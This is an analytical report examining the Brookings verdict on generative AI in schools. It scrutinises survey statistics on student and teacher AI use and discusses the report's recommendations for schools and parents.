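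A less accurate model doesn't necessarily lead to less learning. A meta-analysis of university studies found no significant difference in learning between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, the free and paid models of 2023. Errors matter more when a child works alone and doesn't know enough to spot them. A school system could cheaply measure the current gap in accuracy by putting a few hundred textbook questions to free and paid chatbots and having teachers mark the answers without knowing which chatbot gave them.

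A test comparing free and paid models should include questions in several languages. Burns and colleagues compare the most widely spoken languages with those most used online and find that the two lists differ. A model has less text to learn from in a language that is rare on the internet. A paid subscription may not do much to make up for this, so the gap between languages could remain even if every student had one.

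How children use AI may matter more than what they can afford. In CDT's survey, 81 percent of parents with household incomes of $100,000 or more said their child had used AI, compared with 58 percent of those with incomes under $50,000. If the risks of AI overshadow its benefits, the children who use it less are better off. The difference in access is unfair to poorer children only if they miss out on uses that help them.

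Brookings expects privileged students to use AI to extend their abilities and disadvantaged students to use it in place of thinking, as happened with earlier technologies. Some evidence now supports this. Langreo and Baker report a survey of 3,000 students by the nonprofit Britebound, in which Black teenagers, and public-school teenagers whose parents lack a four-year degree, were more likely than their peers to use AI only to seek answers. ConnectSafely's *AI Chatbots & Teen Social Emotional Skills* adds that ChatGPT is more common among teenagers in higher-income households, while lower- and middle-income teenagers are more likely to use Character.ai, an app for chatting with AI characters. These findings don't measure learning, and in the Chinese exam study the stronger students lost more. But the findings suggest that giving every school the best model would leave much of the inequality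 in place.

AI can also reduce inequality, most obviously for children whom schools exclude or serve badly. Even a somewhat unreliable model may be good enough for the WhatsApp lessons for Afghan girls, because staff can correct a lesson before they send it. Students with disabilities may benefit too. In CDT's survey, 73 percent of those with formal support plans had had conversations with AI, compared with 63 percent of their classmates. Common Sense Media found that students with these plans were also more likely to customize AI tools to their learning needs.

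These cases depend more on someone preparing the material and knowing what the child needs than on having the most expensive model, and some don't require it. A school with little money might therefore do better to pay a teacher to build and check lessons with a free model than to buy every student a subscription.

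## How the verdict compares with surveys of AI use

On January 30, 2026, two weeks after the Brookings report appeared, Vilcarino, writing in the trade newspaper Education Week, contrasted the report's verdict that the risk of AI to students outweighs its benefits with figures on how many people already use it. She cited data from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) showing that 85 percent of teachers and 86 percent of students used AI at some level in the 2024–25 school year. She also cited data from the College Board, the nonprofit that runs the SAT, showing that 69 percent of high school students regularly used AI tools to find information and 54 percent used them to answer questions.

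"Yet" suggests that the figures count against the verdict, or at least that the verdict came too late to matter. But the newsletter writer fitzyhistory supported the verdict, writing that it won't surprise most teachers because "they are living the reality every day". *Rising Use of AI in Schools Comes With Big Downsides for Students* (Vilcarino and Langreo, 2025), published in Education Week in October 2025, had also opened with CDT's two percentages as a reason for concern. Since the same numbers can be used to support both sides, it matters what they measure.

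### How the press reported the verdict

News outlets differed mainly in how many of the verdict's qualifications they kept. NPR's headline uses "outweigh", but its first sentence says the risks "currently overshadow" the benefits. Vilcarino's opening sentence has no such qualifier, although most of her article is an interview in which Winthrop describes real benefits. Fortune and The 74 went further, reporting a "measurable decline" in critical thinking and harm that productivity can't offset. Someone who read only those two would think researchers had measured lasting damage.

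The Brookings report's wording is partly why journalists wrote that AI had already done damage. Its verdict is about a trajectory, but NPR also quotes the full report as saying that "the damages it has already caused are daunting". Journalists were wrong, though, to present the damage as measured or permanent, since the report calls it "fixable" and relies largely on what participants said.

### What CDT counted as using AI

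The figures for teachers and students come from *Hand in Hand*, the CDT report by Laird and colleagues. Between June and August 2025, CDT surveyed 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12 and 806 teachers in grades 6 to 12 online about the school year that had just ended. Quotas and weighting made the samples resemble the national population, though people who answer online surveys may be keener on technology than others. The surveys didn't cover elementary schools, and "86 percent of students" refers only to high school students.

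Education Week's figure of 86 percent includes students who had used AI for school or for personal reasons. Fifty percent had used it for school and 73 percent for personal reasons, so about 37 percent must have done both. That leaves roughly 36 percent who had used AI only for personal reasons and 13 percent who had used it only for school. More than two-fifths of that 86 percent had therefore not used AI for school.

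The teachers' 85 percent has a narrower scope, covering those who said that AI was used in their class in at least one of ten listed ways. Its closest match is the students' 50 percent for school, although putting it beside their 86 percent makes teachers and students look equally keen. MeriTalk SLG, a news site on state and local government technology, reported the survey with the 50 percent figure, so its readers would have got quite a different impression from Education Week's readers.

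Even 85 and 50 aren't exactly comparable, because people shown a list of ten uses remember some they would otherwise forget. The most common use was developing curriculum and content, at 69 percent. The list also includes adaptive testing, at 41 percent, in which a program adjusts the difficulty of questions to a student's answers. Schools had such tests long before ChatGPT. 24 percent of teachers said that AI had been added automatically to a tool they already had, so some of them became users without deciding to.

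About 32 percent of teachers reported at most two of the ten uses. Since 15 percent reported none, about 17 percent reported one or two. A teacher who once had AI suggest a quiz counts among the 85 percent who reported any use, as does one who relies on it for planning, grading and testing.

The students also seem to have understood "AI" broadly. CDT asked about back-and-forth conversations with AI, for instance with a chatbot. In one comparison, Laird and colleagues report 676 students who had had such a conversation and 209 who hadn't or weren't sure. These 885 students are evidently the AI users, since 885 is almost exactly 86 percent of 1,030. Nearly a quarter of them couldn't say that they had ever had such a conversation. They may have been thinking of image generators or the AI summaries above search results, which have little to do with the harms that Brookings describes.

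### How 86 percent can mean rare or daily use

*Hand in Hand* gives no minimum frequency for the 86 percent, so a single use presumably counts. If 86 of the 100 students at one high school tried AI once during the school year, and 86 of the 100 at another used it every school day, the survey figure would be 86 percent at both.

The third school follows the frequencies that CDT found. Sixty-seven percent of all students had had conversations with AI. Of those, 16 percent did so every day, 28 percent a few days a week, 12 percent once a week, 27 percent once or a few times a month and 14 percent a few times a year. The table counts "a few days a week" as three days a week, "once or a few times a month" as two days a month and "a few times a year" as three days a year. It leaves out the 3 percent who were unsure.

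| School of 100 students | Students who have used AI | Student-days of use in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every user tries AI once | 86 | 86 |
| Every user uses AI each school day | 86 | 15,480 |
| Use follows CDT's frequencies (conversations only) | 86 | About 4,600 |

Total AI use differs 180-fold between the first two schools, yet the survey figure is the same for both. The third school falls between them. About 11 of its 100 students talk to AI every day and another 19 a few days a week, and those 30 account for more than four-fifths of the school's total use. Any harm from heavy use would fall mostly on them, but a count of everyone who has ever used AI can't show how many such students there are.

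Vilcarino wrote "at some level", which is accurate, but readers will probably take 86 percent as a measure of how much students use AI.

### The College Board's 69 percent

Education Week's other two figures have a more serious problem, because they don't measure use. They come from *U.S. High School Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Adair, Howell and colleagues, 2025), a College Board brief that draws on several surveys. In October 2024, the College Board asked roughly 1,000 high school students, "When do you think AI is most helpful?" Students could choose any number of answers. Sixty-nine percent chose "when I need information" and 54 percent chose "when I have questions that need to be answered".

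A student who had never used a chatbot could have ticked both. The question doesn't mention frequency of use, schoolwork or generative AI. The word "regularly" seems to have come from Education Week, which first used it in its October report on the brief, *Teachers Worry AI Will Impede Students' Critical Thinking Skills* (Klein, 2025). Vilcarino's article used it again three months later.

The mistake is easy to make because the brief also gives a 69 percent figure that does measure use. In May 2025, 69 percent of high school students reported using ChatGPT for school assignments and homework.

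In separate surveys of about 600 students each, the College Board did ask, "How frequently do you use generative AI tools for schoolwork?" The share who used them at all rose from 79 percent in January 2025 to 84 percent in May. Adair and colleagues call this growth, and it probably is. But with samples this size, the margin of error on the difference would be more than four points even if the students were a random sample, so the true rise could be tiny.

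The 84 percent figure counts students who answered "rarely" as users. In the four surveys between January and May, between 52 and 61 percent of students answered "often" or "sometimes", so at least 23 percent of students in May were counted only because they answered "rarely". The College Board's press release on a later brief gives the share for "often" or "sometimes" as nearly 60 percent. Education Week would have done better to quote that figure than either of those it chose.

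### How many students use AI for schoolwork?

Two other national surveys from 2025 covered schoolwork. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted between September 25 and October 9, 2025. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) draws on RAND's American Youth Panel. The share of students who used AI for homework rose from 48 percent in May 2025 to 62 percent in December, mostly because of younger students, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026).

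| Who answered | When | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle school to college students (RAND) | May 2025 | Using AI for homework | 48% |
| High school students (College Board) | May 2025 | Using generative AI for schoolwork, even "rarely" | 84% |
| Students in grades 9–12 (CDT) | June–August 2025 | Having used AI for school | 50% |
| Teenagers aged 13–17 (Pew) | September–October 2025 | Ever having used a chatbot for help with schoolwork | 54% |
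| Middle school to college students (RAND) | December 2025 | Using AI for homework | 62% |

The College Board's 84 percent is far above the other surveys' figures. Without the "rarely" answers, it drops to around 60 percent at most, which is close to the others. The wording of the questions may explain the gap. A student who once asked ChatGPT about a chemistry problem might answer no when asked if she uses AI for homework, but choose "rarely" over "never" on a scale with both. Unlike Pew, the College Board also didn't weight its answers to match the population.

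Judging by the surveys, about half of American high school students were using AI for schoolwork in mid-2025, and probably more by the end of the year. Some sources still give higher figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely read annual survey of the field, reports that four out of five high school and college students use AI for schoolwork.

Comparing surveys from different organizations can also show growth that didn't happen or make real growth look faster than it was. Adair and colleagues describe the rise of ChatGPT as steep, citing Pew surveys in which 13 percent of teenagers had used it for schoolwork in 2023 and 26 percent in 2024, and then their own figure of 69 percent for May 2025. But in the fall of 2025, Pew found only 54 percent for all chatbots combined. The gap surely reflects differences between the surveys rather than a drop in use over the summer.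 Pew's own surveys still show rapid growth, with use roughly doubling in a year, though Pew also broadened its question from ChatGPT to chatbots in general.

Pew's survey is probably the best of these. Pew recruits its panel at random, originally by phone and now from postal addresses, and provides internet access to members who lack it. One weakness is that parents had to agree before Pew could contact a teenager, and 449 of about 2,070 eligible parents didn't. If those parents were stricter than average about technology, the true figures for AI use are a little lower.

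Brookings' own survey of 303 teachers in the United States and India can't add much to these national figures. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of almost six percentage points, and the two school systems are so different that a combined percentage wouldn't accurately describe either one.

### How often, and for what

Pew asked teenagers how much of their schoolwork they do with the help of chatbots, the most useful of its questions for assessing the Brookings verdict. Ten percent said all or most, 21 percent some, 23 percent a little and 45 percent none.

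The surveys differ on daily use. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, another Pew report (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025), found that about three in ten teenagers use chatbots every day, while CDT's figures imply 11 percent. CDT asked in the summer, when ChatGPT use drops, and Pew asked a few weeks into the school year. CDT also asked about back-and-forth conversations, so its figure might leave out students who type in one question and copy the answer. These differences could explain much of the gap, but nobody has tested whether they do.

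Purposes are even harder to measure. Pew found that 48 percent of teenagers had used chatbots to help research a topic for school, 43 percent to help solve a math problem and 35 percent to help edit something they had written. The math category includes both students who ask for a hint and those who copy the solution. Pew's question would therefore not have distinguished between the two groups of chatbot users in the Turkish trial, those who got answers and those who got hints.

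CDT came closest to asking about misuse. Laird and colleagues found that 53 percent of students said they or a friend had used AI for help with a homework assignment when the teacher didn't allow it, and 64 percent said the same of using it for tutoring or feedback on a subject. Because the answers include friends, both figures overstate how many students had done these things themselves, as do CDT's figures on AI companions. They still show that most students are familiar with both kinds of use.

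Students may define cheating more narrowly than their teachers do. *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*, a California School Boards Association article on the RAND survey, reports that only 45 percent of students agreed that getting direct answers to homework was cheating, and 80 percent said that using AI to understand an assignment wasn't. Many students who get homework answers from a chatbot therefore see no reason to hide it, which should make their survey answers more honest. For the same reason, a question about "cheating with AI" would miss much of the behavior that worries Brookings.

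The newest national survey of teenagers is from Common Sense Media. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, ran it from April 30 to May 14, 2026, according to Education Week (2026). The title of Common Sense Media's press release, *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), claims much more than teenagers can report about themselves. They can say which tasks they gave to a chatbot, but researchers would need tests to find out whether they think less well as a result.

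### Surveys of teachers disagree too

Estimates for teachers differ just as widely. Colleges4us' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?*, a secondhand account of RAND's data, reports that 53 percent of core-subject teachers used AI in 2025. CDT's figure for a similar period is 85 percent. The two organizations surveyed different groups of teachers, and CDT's list of ten uses, some of them older than generative AI, would be expected to count more teachers as users.

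Teachers' reported use of AI also varies by subject and grade. In RAND's survey for the 2023–24 school year, almost 40 percent of English and science teachers reported using AI, compared with 20 percent of math and general elementary teachers. CDT left out the elementary grades, and that omission alone would raise its figure.

A more recent survey, Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools*, found in July 2026 that 84 percent of 1,019 educators had experience using AI tools. Comparing this with CDT's 85 percent a year earlier can't show whether teachers' use has leveled off, because Morning Consult's sample includes principals and district staff as well as teachers at all grade levels, and "experience" isn't limited to the classroom. IBM, which sells AI products, commissioned the survey.

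CDT's 85 percent figure has lasted longest in the press. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) still cited it in June 2026, a year after the end of the school year that the figure describes.

### Do schools that use AI more have more problems?

CDT also found that people who reported many uses of AI at school reported more problems. On this basis, Laird and colleagues list four kinds of risk, "all of which increase the more that a school uses AI": data breaches, sexual harassment and bullying through technology, AI systems that don't work as intended, and troubling interactions between students and AI.

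Evidence that more AI in schools caused these problems would be important support for the Brookings verdict, but CDT didn't measure how much AI any school used. It grouped students by how many of six uses of AI they reported in their own classes, and teachers by how many of ten they reported. Two students at the same school could land in different groups because one has a history teacher who likes AI, or because one pays more attention. The results therefore can't be read directly as a comparison between schools that use more and less AI.

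For one of the four risks, cause and effect are fairly clear, because using more AI creates more opportunities for it to fail. Among teachers with up to two uses of AI, 10 percent said that an AI system at their school had failed to work as described, treated students unfairly or damaged the community's trust. The share was 22 percent among teachers with three to six uses and 38 percent among those with seven to ten.

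That pattern would appear even if each use were no riskier at schools with a lot of AI. Suppose every use has a 6 percent chance of going wrong in a given year, independent of the teacher's other uses. A teacher with two uses then has a 12 percent chance of at least one problem, a teacher with four has a 22 percent chance (1 − 0.94⁴), and a teacher with eight has a 39 percent chance. These figures are very close to CDT's result.

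The students' answers are harder to explain. Of those who reported few uses of AI in their classes, 10 percent said that they or someone they knew had used a chatbot so much for personal reasons that it hurt their studies, compared with 23 percent of those who reported many uses. Lessons with AI might have introduced some of these students to chatbots. But, as with the deepfakes, students who are interested in AI may notice more of it in class, and they probably use it more at home.

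Some of the gap may also come from how people fill in questionnaires. A student who clicks yes quickly will report more uses of AI and more problems. CDT could check for this by adding a question about something AI can't affect, such as whether anyone in the student's grade had broken a bone that year. If the students who report many uses of AI also report more broken bones, part of the gap comes from a habit of saying yes. This explanation fits the teachers less well, because those who used AI most were less likely to agree with several criticisms of it.

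A better study would identify each school's AI tools from its records instead of from students' memories. It would follow schools from before they adopted the tools until a year or two after, and compare them with similar schools that hadn't adopted them yet. Even then, comparing data breaches would require care, since a large district has both more software and more records worth stealing.

CDT's report correctly says that AI use is "correlated with" the risks. The press release, Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools*, is less careful, since its title goes on to refer to "negative effects on students". Elizabeth Laird, the report's first author, also told GovTech that growing use of AI in schools was starting to "affect real-life relationships". The article supported this by saying that 56 percent of students feel less connected to their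 teachers when using AI and 52 percent would rather work with AI than with a teacher, but those figures cover only students who reported many uses of AI. Among all students, the figures are 50 and 38 percent.

### Does high use count against the verdict?

High use of AI is a premise of the Brookings verdict, so it isn't an argument against it. Winthrop told Vilcarino that young people "encounter Gen AI everywhere" as part of her explanation for the harm. If only 5 percent of students used AI, Burns and colleagues would have had much less to worry about. "Yet the reality is" would be a fair reply to someone who proposed a ban, since a ban has to deal with the access most students already have, but the report doesn't propose one.

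Millions of students use AI, and most of them find it helpful. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 26 percent of all teenagers said chatbots had been extremely or very helpful for completing their schoolwork, 25 percent said somewhat helpful, and only 3 percent said they were of little or no help. But this doesn't show that chatbots help students learn, because a chatbot can help them complete schoolwork by writing the whole essay. Students can also misjudge how much they have learned with a chatbot, as those in the Turkish trial did.

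Many students also use AI while believing that it is bad for them, so their use doesn't necessarily show confidence in it. MeriTalk SLG's *AI Use for Homework Jumps, Schools Urged to Clarify Rules* (2026) reports that 67 percent of students in the RAND survey said using AI more for schoolwork harms critical thinking. That share rose by more than ten points in ten months, while use was also rising.

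The College Board's October 2024 survey, which produced the 69 percent figure, also asked students how much they believed that the benefits of using AI are greater than the risks. Half neither agreed nor disagreed, a quarter agreed and a quarter disagreed. This question is much closer to the Brookings verdict, so the answers make a better comparison than the figure Education Week used, although students' opinions can't show whether the verdict is right either.

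For much the same reasons, high use doesn't confirm the verdict. It shows that many students are exposed to AI, but not how the exposure affects them. Students' own worry doesn't prove harm either, as RAND's Heather Schwartz pointed out to Education Week (2026), though she added that a handful of studies were showing that AI works "like a crutch for students".

In Pew's class of 30, 16 students use chatbots for schoolwork. Three of them do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, and six do some of it that way. Suppose that users who hand over their thinking lose something and the other users gain. If one student's loss equals another's gain, the class is worse off once nine of the 16 hand over their thinking. If the loss is three times as large, the class is worse off once five do. It is therefore worse off in both cases if the three and the six all hand over their thinking,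 and better off in both if only the three do. Neither Pew nor anyone else has asked the questions that would show which of these is closer to the truth.

A more useful survey would ask about a student's most recent assignment, because people remember one evening better than a whole year. It would ask whether the student used AI, what they typed, what they did with the answer, and whether they could have explained their work to the teacher afterward. Chat logs, collected with the students' permission, would be more useful still.

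### Use is ahead of guidance

One reading of the surveys, supported by good evidence, is that students took up AI faster than schools could put protections in place. Only 48 percent of students in CDT's survey had received any information from their school about using AI, and only 17 percent had heard about its general risks. Just 11 percent of teachers had training on what to do if a student's use of AI seems to be harming their well-being.

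In Pew's survey, 64 percent of teenagers said that they use chatbots, while 51 percent of parents said that their teenager does. The survey also found that 42 percent of parents had never talked with their teenager about chatbot use.

Many schools also lack rules on AI, though estimates differ. About 30 percent of students in the RAND survey said their school had a schoolwide AI policy, according to CSBA. Stanford HAI reports that half of middle and high schools have one, but that only 6 percent of teachers call the policies clear. Both figures for how common policies are could be right if many schools have policies that students have never heard of.

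In a College Board survey of 364 high school and district administrators in June 2025, 39 percent said that their school or district didn't allow students to use generative AI. That is hard to reconcile with the number of students who were using it for schoolwork, unless many were ignoring the rule or didn't know it existed.

The other reading is that schools have to prepare students for tools they already use. Adair and colleagues found that 93 percent of school and district administrators considered it valuable for students to learn to use AI tools in high school. But most students aren't learning this in class. According to Project Tomorrow's *Students Have Outpaced Adults in AI Adoption* (2026), 45 percent of high school students learn about AI on their own and 27 percent through lessons. In CDT's survey, 12 percent of students said their school had explained what AI is and how it works.

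Parents are less enthusiastic. In Morning Consult's survey, only 40 percent said schools should offer AI literacy as a required or elective course. AI literacy means understanding how AI works, what it gets wrong, and when to use it. Some parents may have taken the term to mean putting more chatbots in the classroom.

Their suspicion isn't unreasonable, because people often slide from one argument to the other. Students' use of ChatGPT at home is a good reason to teach them that it invents sources and agrees with them too readily. A teacher can do that in a few lessons, with printed examples if she likes. But their use at home is not a reason to have them write essays with ChatGPT. Whether AI improves their essays or algebra has to be tested in trials, because the number of students who already use it doesn't affect the answer.

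The two readings are compatible, since teaching students how chatbots go wrong helps protect them. But the RAND results suggest that such lessons won't be enough. Two-thirds of students already believe that relying on AI harms their thinking, yet students used it more for homework in December than in May. They still have deadlines to meet, and a chatbot can still do the work quickly.

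## What the report asks of schools and families

Burns and colleagues sort their twelve recommendations under three pillars. Prosper is about changing teaching so that children can do well in a world full of AI. Prepare covers the knowledge, training and plans schools need in order to use AI well. Protect covers children's privacy, safety, well-being and development.

| Recommendation | Pillar |
|---|---|
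| 1. Shift educational experiences in school | Prosper |
| 2. Co-create educational AI tools with educators, students, parents, and communities | Prosper |
| 3. Use AI tools that teach, not tell | Prosper |
| 4. Conduct research on children's learning and development in an AI world | Prosper |
| 5. Promote holistic AI literacy for students, teachers, parents, and education leaders | Prepare |
| 6. Prepare teachers to teach with and through AI | Prepare |
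| 7. Provide a clear vision for ethical AI use that centers human agency | Prepare |
| 8. Employ innovative financing strategies to close the AI divide | Prepare |
| 9. Break the engagement addiction and design platforms around young people's mental health | Protect |
| 10. Establish comprehensive regulatory frameworks for educational AI | Protect |
| 11. Procure technology that protects students' privacy, safety, and security | Protect |
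| 12. Support families to manage children's AI use at home | Protect |

These titles come from the report's web page, but the ninth is shortened here. fitzyhistory lists different titles for numbers 9 to 12, perhaps from another version of the report.

Recommendations 1, 5, 6, 7 and 12 are the easiest for schools and families to act on themselves. The others mostly concern product design, research, funding, regulation and purchasing. The details below come from Brookings' March 2026 brief, *Recommendations to mitigate risks and harness the benefits of generative AI*.

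### Changing the work students do

Brookings first recommends that schools move away from "transactional task completion", in which students hand in work, collect a grade and go on to the next task. It wants more debate, philosophy, projects and civic work instead. In one example, young children take turns reading aloud. The listener may not interrupt and has to ask a question at the end, which exercises self-control and memory. Older students might debate gene editing in biology class, or switch sides halfway through a debate.

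Brookings acknowledges that people have advocated ideas like these for decades, even centuries, so schools could adopt them without predicting how AI will develop. But large classes, packed timetables and high-stakes tests have kept many schools from doing so, and ChatGPT hasn't removed those obstacles.

The most specific advice is to make teaching "AI-aware, AI-assisted, and, when necessary, AI-resistant". Teachers should work out which parts of their teaching AI could take over or distort. They can then use AI where it supports learning, such as by giving feedback, and keep it out where students need to talk to each other or find their own voice. Brookings doesn't define "AI-aware" separately, but the term seems to mean planning lessons on the assumption that every student has a chatbot.

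### One essay, assigned three ways

Suppose the ninth-grade teacher who taught *Julius Caesar* wants 800 words by Monday on whether Brutus was right to join the plot. ChatGPT can do the whole assignment. She could redesign it in any of these ways.

| Version | At home | In class | What she grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aware | Students write the essay, with or without help | She picks six students by lot and questions each for five minutes | The answers, while the essay itself gets comments but no grade |
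| AI-assisted | Students ask a chatbot for the three best objections to their draft and answer two of them | Before that, students write the draft by hand | The draft, the chat log and the revision together |
| AI-resistant | Students read the scene in which Brutus makes up his mind | Students debate in pairs, switch sides halfway and then write a page by hand | The handwritten page |

The AI-aware version doesn't forbid anything, but a student who can't explain his essay risks a bad grade. Questioning all 30 students for five minutes each would take two and a half hours, or three 50-minute lessons. Questioning six takes half an hour, and the others still have to prepare because they don't know whom the teacher will pick. However, most students then get no grade on a given essay.

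The AI-assisted version probably teaches the most if students do it honestly, since few 14-year-olds have a friend who will come up with three good objections. But a student can also have the chatbot answer its own objections. The teacher can compare the revision with the handwritten draft, but she can't be sure who wrote the revision.

It matters that students write the draft before they use the chatbot. Brookings lists drafting and idea generation among the tasks where AI can support learning, but using it for them is risky in this assignment. The essay is mainly meant to teach students to choose a thesis and put it into words, and a student who gets help with both has little left to practice.

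The AI-resistant version is the hardest to fake because a student who read only an AI summary will struggle when asked to switch sides. But it takes a whole lesson, and a student who normally writes with assistive technology would need an exception.

No trial has compared these three versions. Judging by the Chinese exam study, the choice matters less than whether students do the thinking themselves.

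### Phone bans with an exception for teaching

Brookings includes advice on phones in its first recommendation because phones distract children and almost every app on them now has AI. It supports limits on phone use throughout the school day, including "bell-to-bell" bans that also cover meals and breaks, when children could be talking to each other.

The exception is for lessons in which a teacher allows phones. Brookings intends it for schools without science labs or computers, where a phone may be the only way for students to use technology or learn about AI. A school that gives every student a laptop needs it much less.

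A phone ban can protect attention and lunchtime conversation, but it won't do much about students using AI for homework. The students who photographed their assignments for Snapchat's AI could do that at home. School laptops, which a phone ban doesn't cover, also give students access to chatbots.

### AI literacy and teacher training

Brookings recommends "holistic" AI literacy (recommendation 5), which also covers the ethical, social and cognitive effects of using AI. The lessons don't need much screen time, and for young children they can be offline games. Brookings would spread them across subjects instead of leaving them to computer science. It also suggests training students to teach their classmates short sessions on topics such as how to check an answer and when not to use AI.

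Brookings favors national guidelines, so that what children learn about AI doesn't depend on where they live. It points to China, which requires at least eight hours of AI education a year from the age of six. That minimum averages only about 12 minutes a week over a 40-week school year. Brookings also cites Singapore, where several subjects include lessons on AI's limits and on checking information online, and India, which offers AI as a subject in grades 9 to 12. These examples show that school systems can introduce such lessons, but the brief doesn't include evidence on what students learned or whether they used AI differently afterward.

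In Recommendation 6, Brookings proposes that trainee teachers practice using AI in lessons and that working teachers get training before and while they use it in their classrooms. Part of that training should be in their own subjects, because teachers who know their subject well are better at spotting a chatbot's mistakes. Brookings also proposes "mini-labs", in which students try out a draft activity and tell the teacher how tempting it would be to hand it over to AI. Mini-labs cost little, and students probably know better than any outside trainer how they would avoid the work.

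According to fitzyhistory, only 3 percent of the teachers in Brookings' internal survey said they didn't use AI. But in 78 percent of responses, teachers said they used it mainly for productivity, such as writing emails to parents or making worksheets. Teachers don't learn from either task how to design an assignment that students can't hand over to AI.

### First-year results from Estonia

Estonia has come closest to testing this combination of training and AI literacy. Its AI Leap program started in secondary schools in 2025, before the Brookings report appeared. The program trained teachers and taught students AI literacy. Students in grades 11 and 12 also got ITI, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI developed with Estonian education experts to support reasoning as well as answer questions.

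Winthrop describes the first-year results as better for teachers than for students. Teachers reported saving an average of 1.8 hours a week on administrative tasks, and 44 percent said the tool had helped them shift from delivering knowledge toward encouraging critical thinking. But 73.4 percent agreed that students could produce high-quality work without being able to explain the reasoning behind it.

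Students gave ITI a net promoter score of −27.5, meaning the percentage who were critical of it was 27.5 points higher than the percentage who would enthusiastically recommend it. Many students also said they asked AI before asking a teacher.

Winthrop takes these results as a sign that even well-designed "narrow" AI can have unintended consequences. That is possible, but the teachers didn't say which AI the students used, and students could presumably open ordinary ChatGPT at home. She also doesn't give figures from before the program or from similar schools without it. The results do suggest that training, AI literacy and a carefully designed tool weren't enough to stop students from handing in work they couldn't explain.

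### A school policy on AI

Recommendation 7 is for schools and school systems to have a clear vision of ethical AI use. Its only key action is to create "a solid policy". Brookings offers Washington State's guidance as a model. Under that guidance, good use of AI begins with a person's own input and questions and ends with that person's reflection and editing.

This is a sensible principle but a poor rule for homework. A student who types in the essay question, copies the answer and changes a few sentences has arguably begun with human input and ended with human editing. She has still gone against the intent of the Washington guidance, which also says that AI shouldn't replace students' development. A rule she can apply directly to an assignment, such as "write your own draft before you open a chatbot", would help her more.

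Brookings adds that, according to studies, teachers and students are more likely to use AI when their school has a policy on it. It seems to count this in favor of having a policy, but given the report's verdict, more use is an improvement only if it is the right kind. The link may also arise because schools that already like AI are quicker to write policies.

### What Brookings advises parents to do

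Recommendation 12 contains the report's advice for the home. Brookings suggests that parents:

- talk with their children about what long hours on a screen take away from, such as sleep, exercise and time with friends;
- discuss why an AI friend isn't a companion in the way that a friend at school is;
- make a plan together to limit screen time, including time with AI;
- review the content of their children's online interactions;
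- set an example with their own use of technology.

This is reasonable advice, and the first two suggestions need only a conversation. But the brief doesn't specify how many hours are too many, or how the advice should change with age. Reading an eight-year-old's chats is ordinary supervision, but a 16-year-old whose parents read hers may move her private conversations to an app they don't know about.

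Surprisingly, the advice also leaves out homework, a major concern of the report. Screen time is a rough guide at best, because copying an essay takes five minutes, while practising French verbs with a chatbot might take an hour. It is still of some use, since the Chinese students who used AI most also had the largest exam losses. But a parent would probably learn more by asking a child to explain last night's essay without looking at it.

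Brookings suggests that students host a forum every three months to explain which AI tools the school uses, where the data goes and how families can opt out of sharing it. Schools haven't meaningfully involved most parents in decisions about AI, according to *Agency in the Algorithm*, a report from the education nonprofit Bellwether (Harding, Croft and colleagues, 2026).

Brookings criticizes technology companies for leaving much of the responsibility for children's safety to busy families. Its own recommendations give those families more to do, although Brookings also wants pediatricians, sports coaches and religious leaders to pass on safety information. It recommends several free guides, including ones from Common Sense Media, Singapore's government and HP México. HP sells computers, so its guide might not be the best place for a worried parent to start.

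### Can a school act on this advice?

The report's twelve recommendations contain 44 "key actions", 17 of them in the five recommendations for schools and homes. Few principals could take on 17 new projects at once. Brookings counts changing students' work and AI literacy among the most important steps, but it doesn't rank the actions by cost or strength of evidence.

Penuel makes a similar criticism. According to the National Education Policy Center, he found minimal guidance on how to evaluate or carry out the recommendations and little clarity about who should do so. The brief partly addresses the question of who with a table showing which of eight groups should lead each recommendation and which should support it. The groups are governments, education funders, technology companies, education systems, civil society organizations, families and communities, researchers, and students.

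The Center published its summary of Penuel's review on March 12, 2026. The brief is dated the same month, but Brookings doesn't present it as a reply to Penuel. In the table, "education systems" could mean a national ministry, a district or a single school, and Brookings notes that the roles may differ from country to country. The table also gives no guidance on choosing among the actions.

fitzyhistory calls the recommendations "largely abstract". That is fair to the titles and to the policy recommendation, but less so to the phone rules, the mini-labs and the family forums, which a school could start this term.

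The newsletter also calls it too modest to ask each group to advance at least one recommendation over three years. A student who was in ninth grade when the report appeared will be a senior by then. Three years is far too long for a school AI policy, but it would be very fast for changing how a whole school system teaches. The March brief asks for more than the web page did, urging everyone to choose at least one recommendation "and preferably several".

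A school that can manage only one change should probably stop grading work that students do unsupervised, which would remove the reward for copying. The school wouldn't have to buy anything. Teachers would have to find class time for the graded work, but that is a smaller burden than redesigning the curriculum.

fitzyhistory's strongest objection is about motive. Schools have resisted reform for more than a century, and the report says that AI shouldn't drive educational change, but the newsletter finds no other driver in it.

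### Going slow

By September 2026, parents were applying some of that pressure. New York City's draft guidance on AI in schools drew about 6,500 public comments, which Winthrop writes contributed to the city's decision to impose a one-year moratorium on student use. Los Angeles adopted a one-year moratorium at about the same time, and in the spring Utah had passed a law limiting students' use of AI and screens. So far, the pressure has led more readily to restrictions than to the new kinds of teaching that Brookings wants.

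Winthrop supports the slowdown. Her model is a school district leader who told her in 2025 that he wanted to "slow down to go fast". Before introducing new tools, his team audited screen time across the district and reviewed which teaching was AI-aware, AI-assisted or AI-resistant. Other districts could copy this, though Winthrop doesn't report what the audit found or what changed afterward.

A moratorium goes further than the January report advises. But New York and Utah still let teachers use AI for many professional purposes. They also make exceptions for computer science and career courses, assistive technology, and students learning the language of instruction. These exceptions cover much of what the report calls narrow use. Winthrop doesn't suggest that any of these governments acted on the Brookings report, and the two city moratoriums are too recent to have results.

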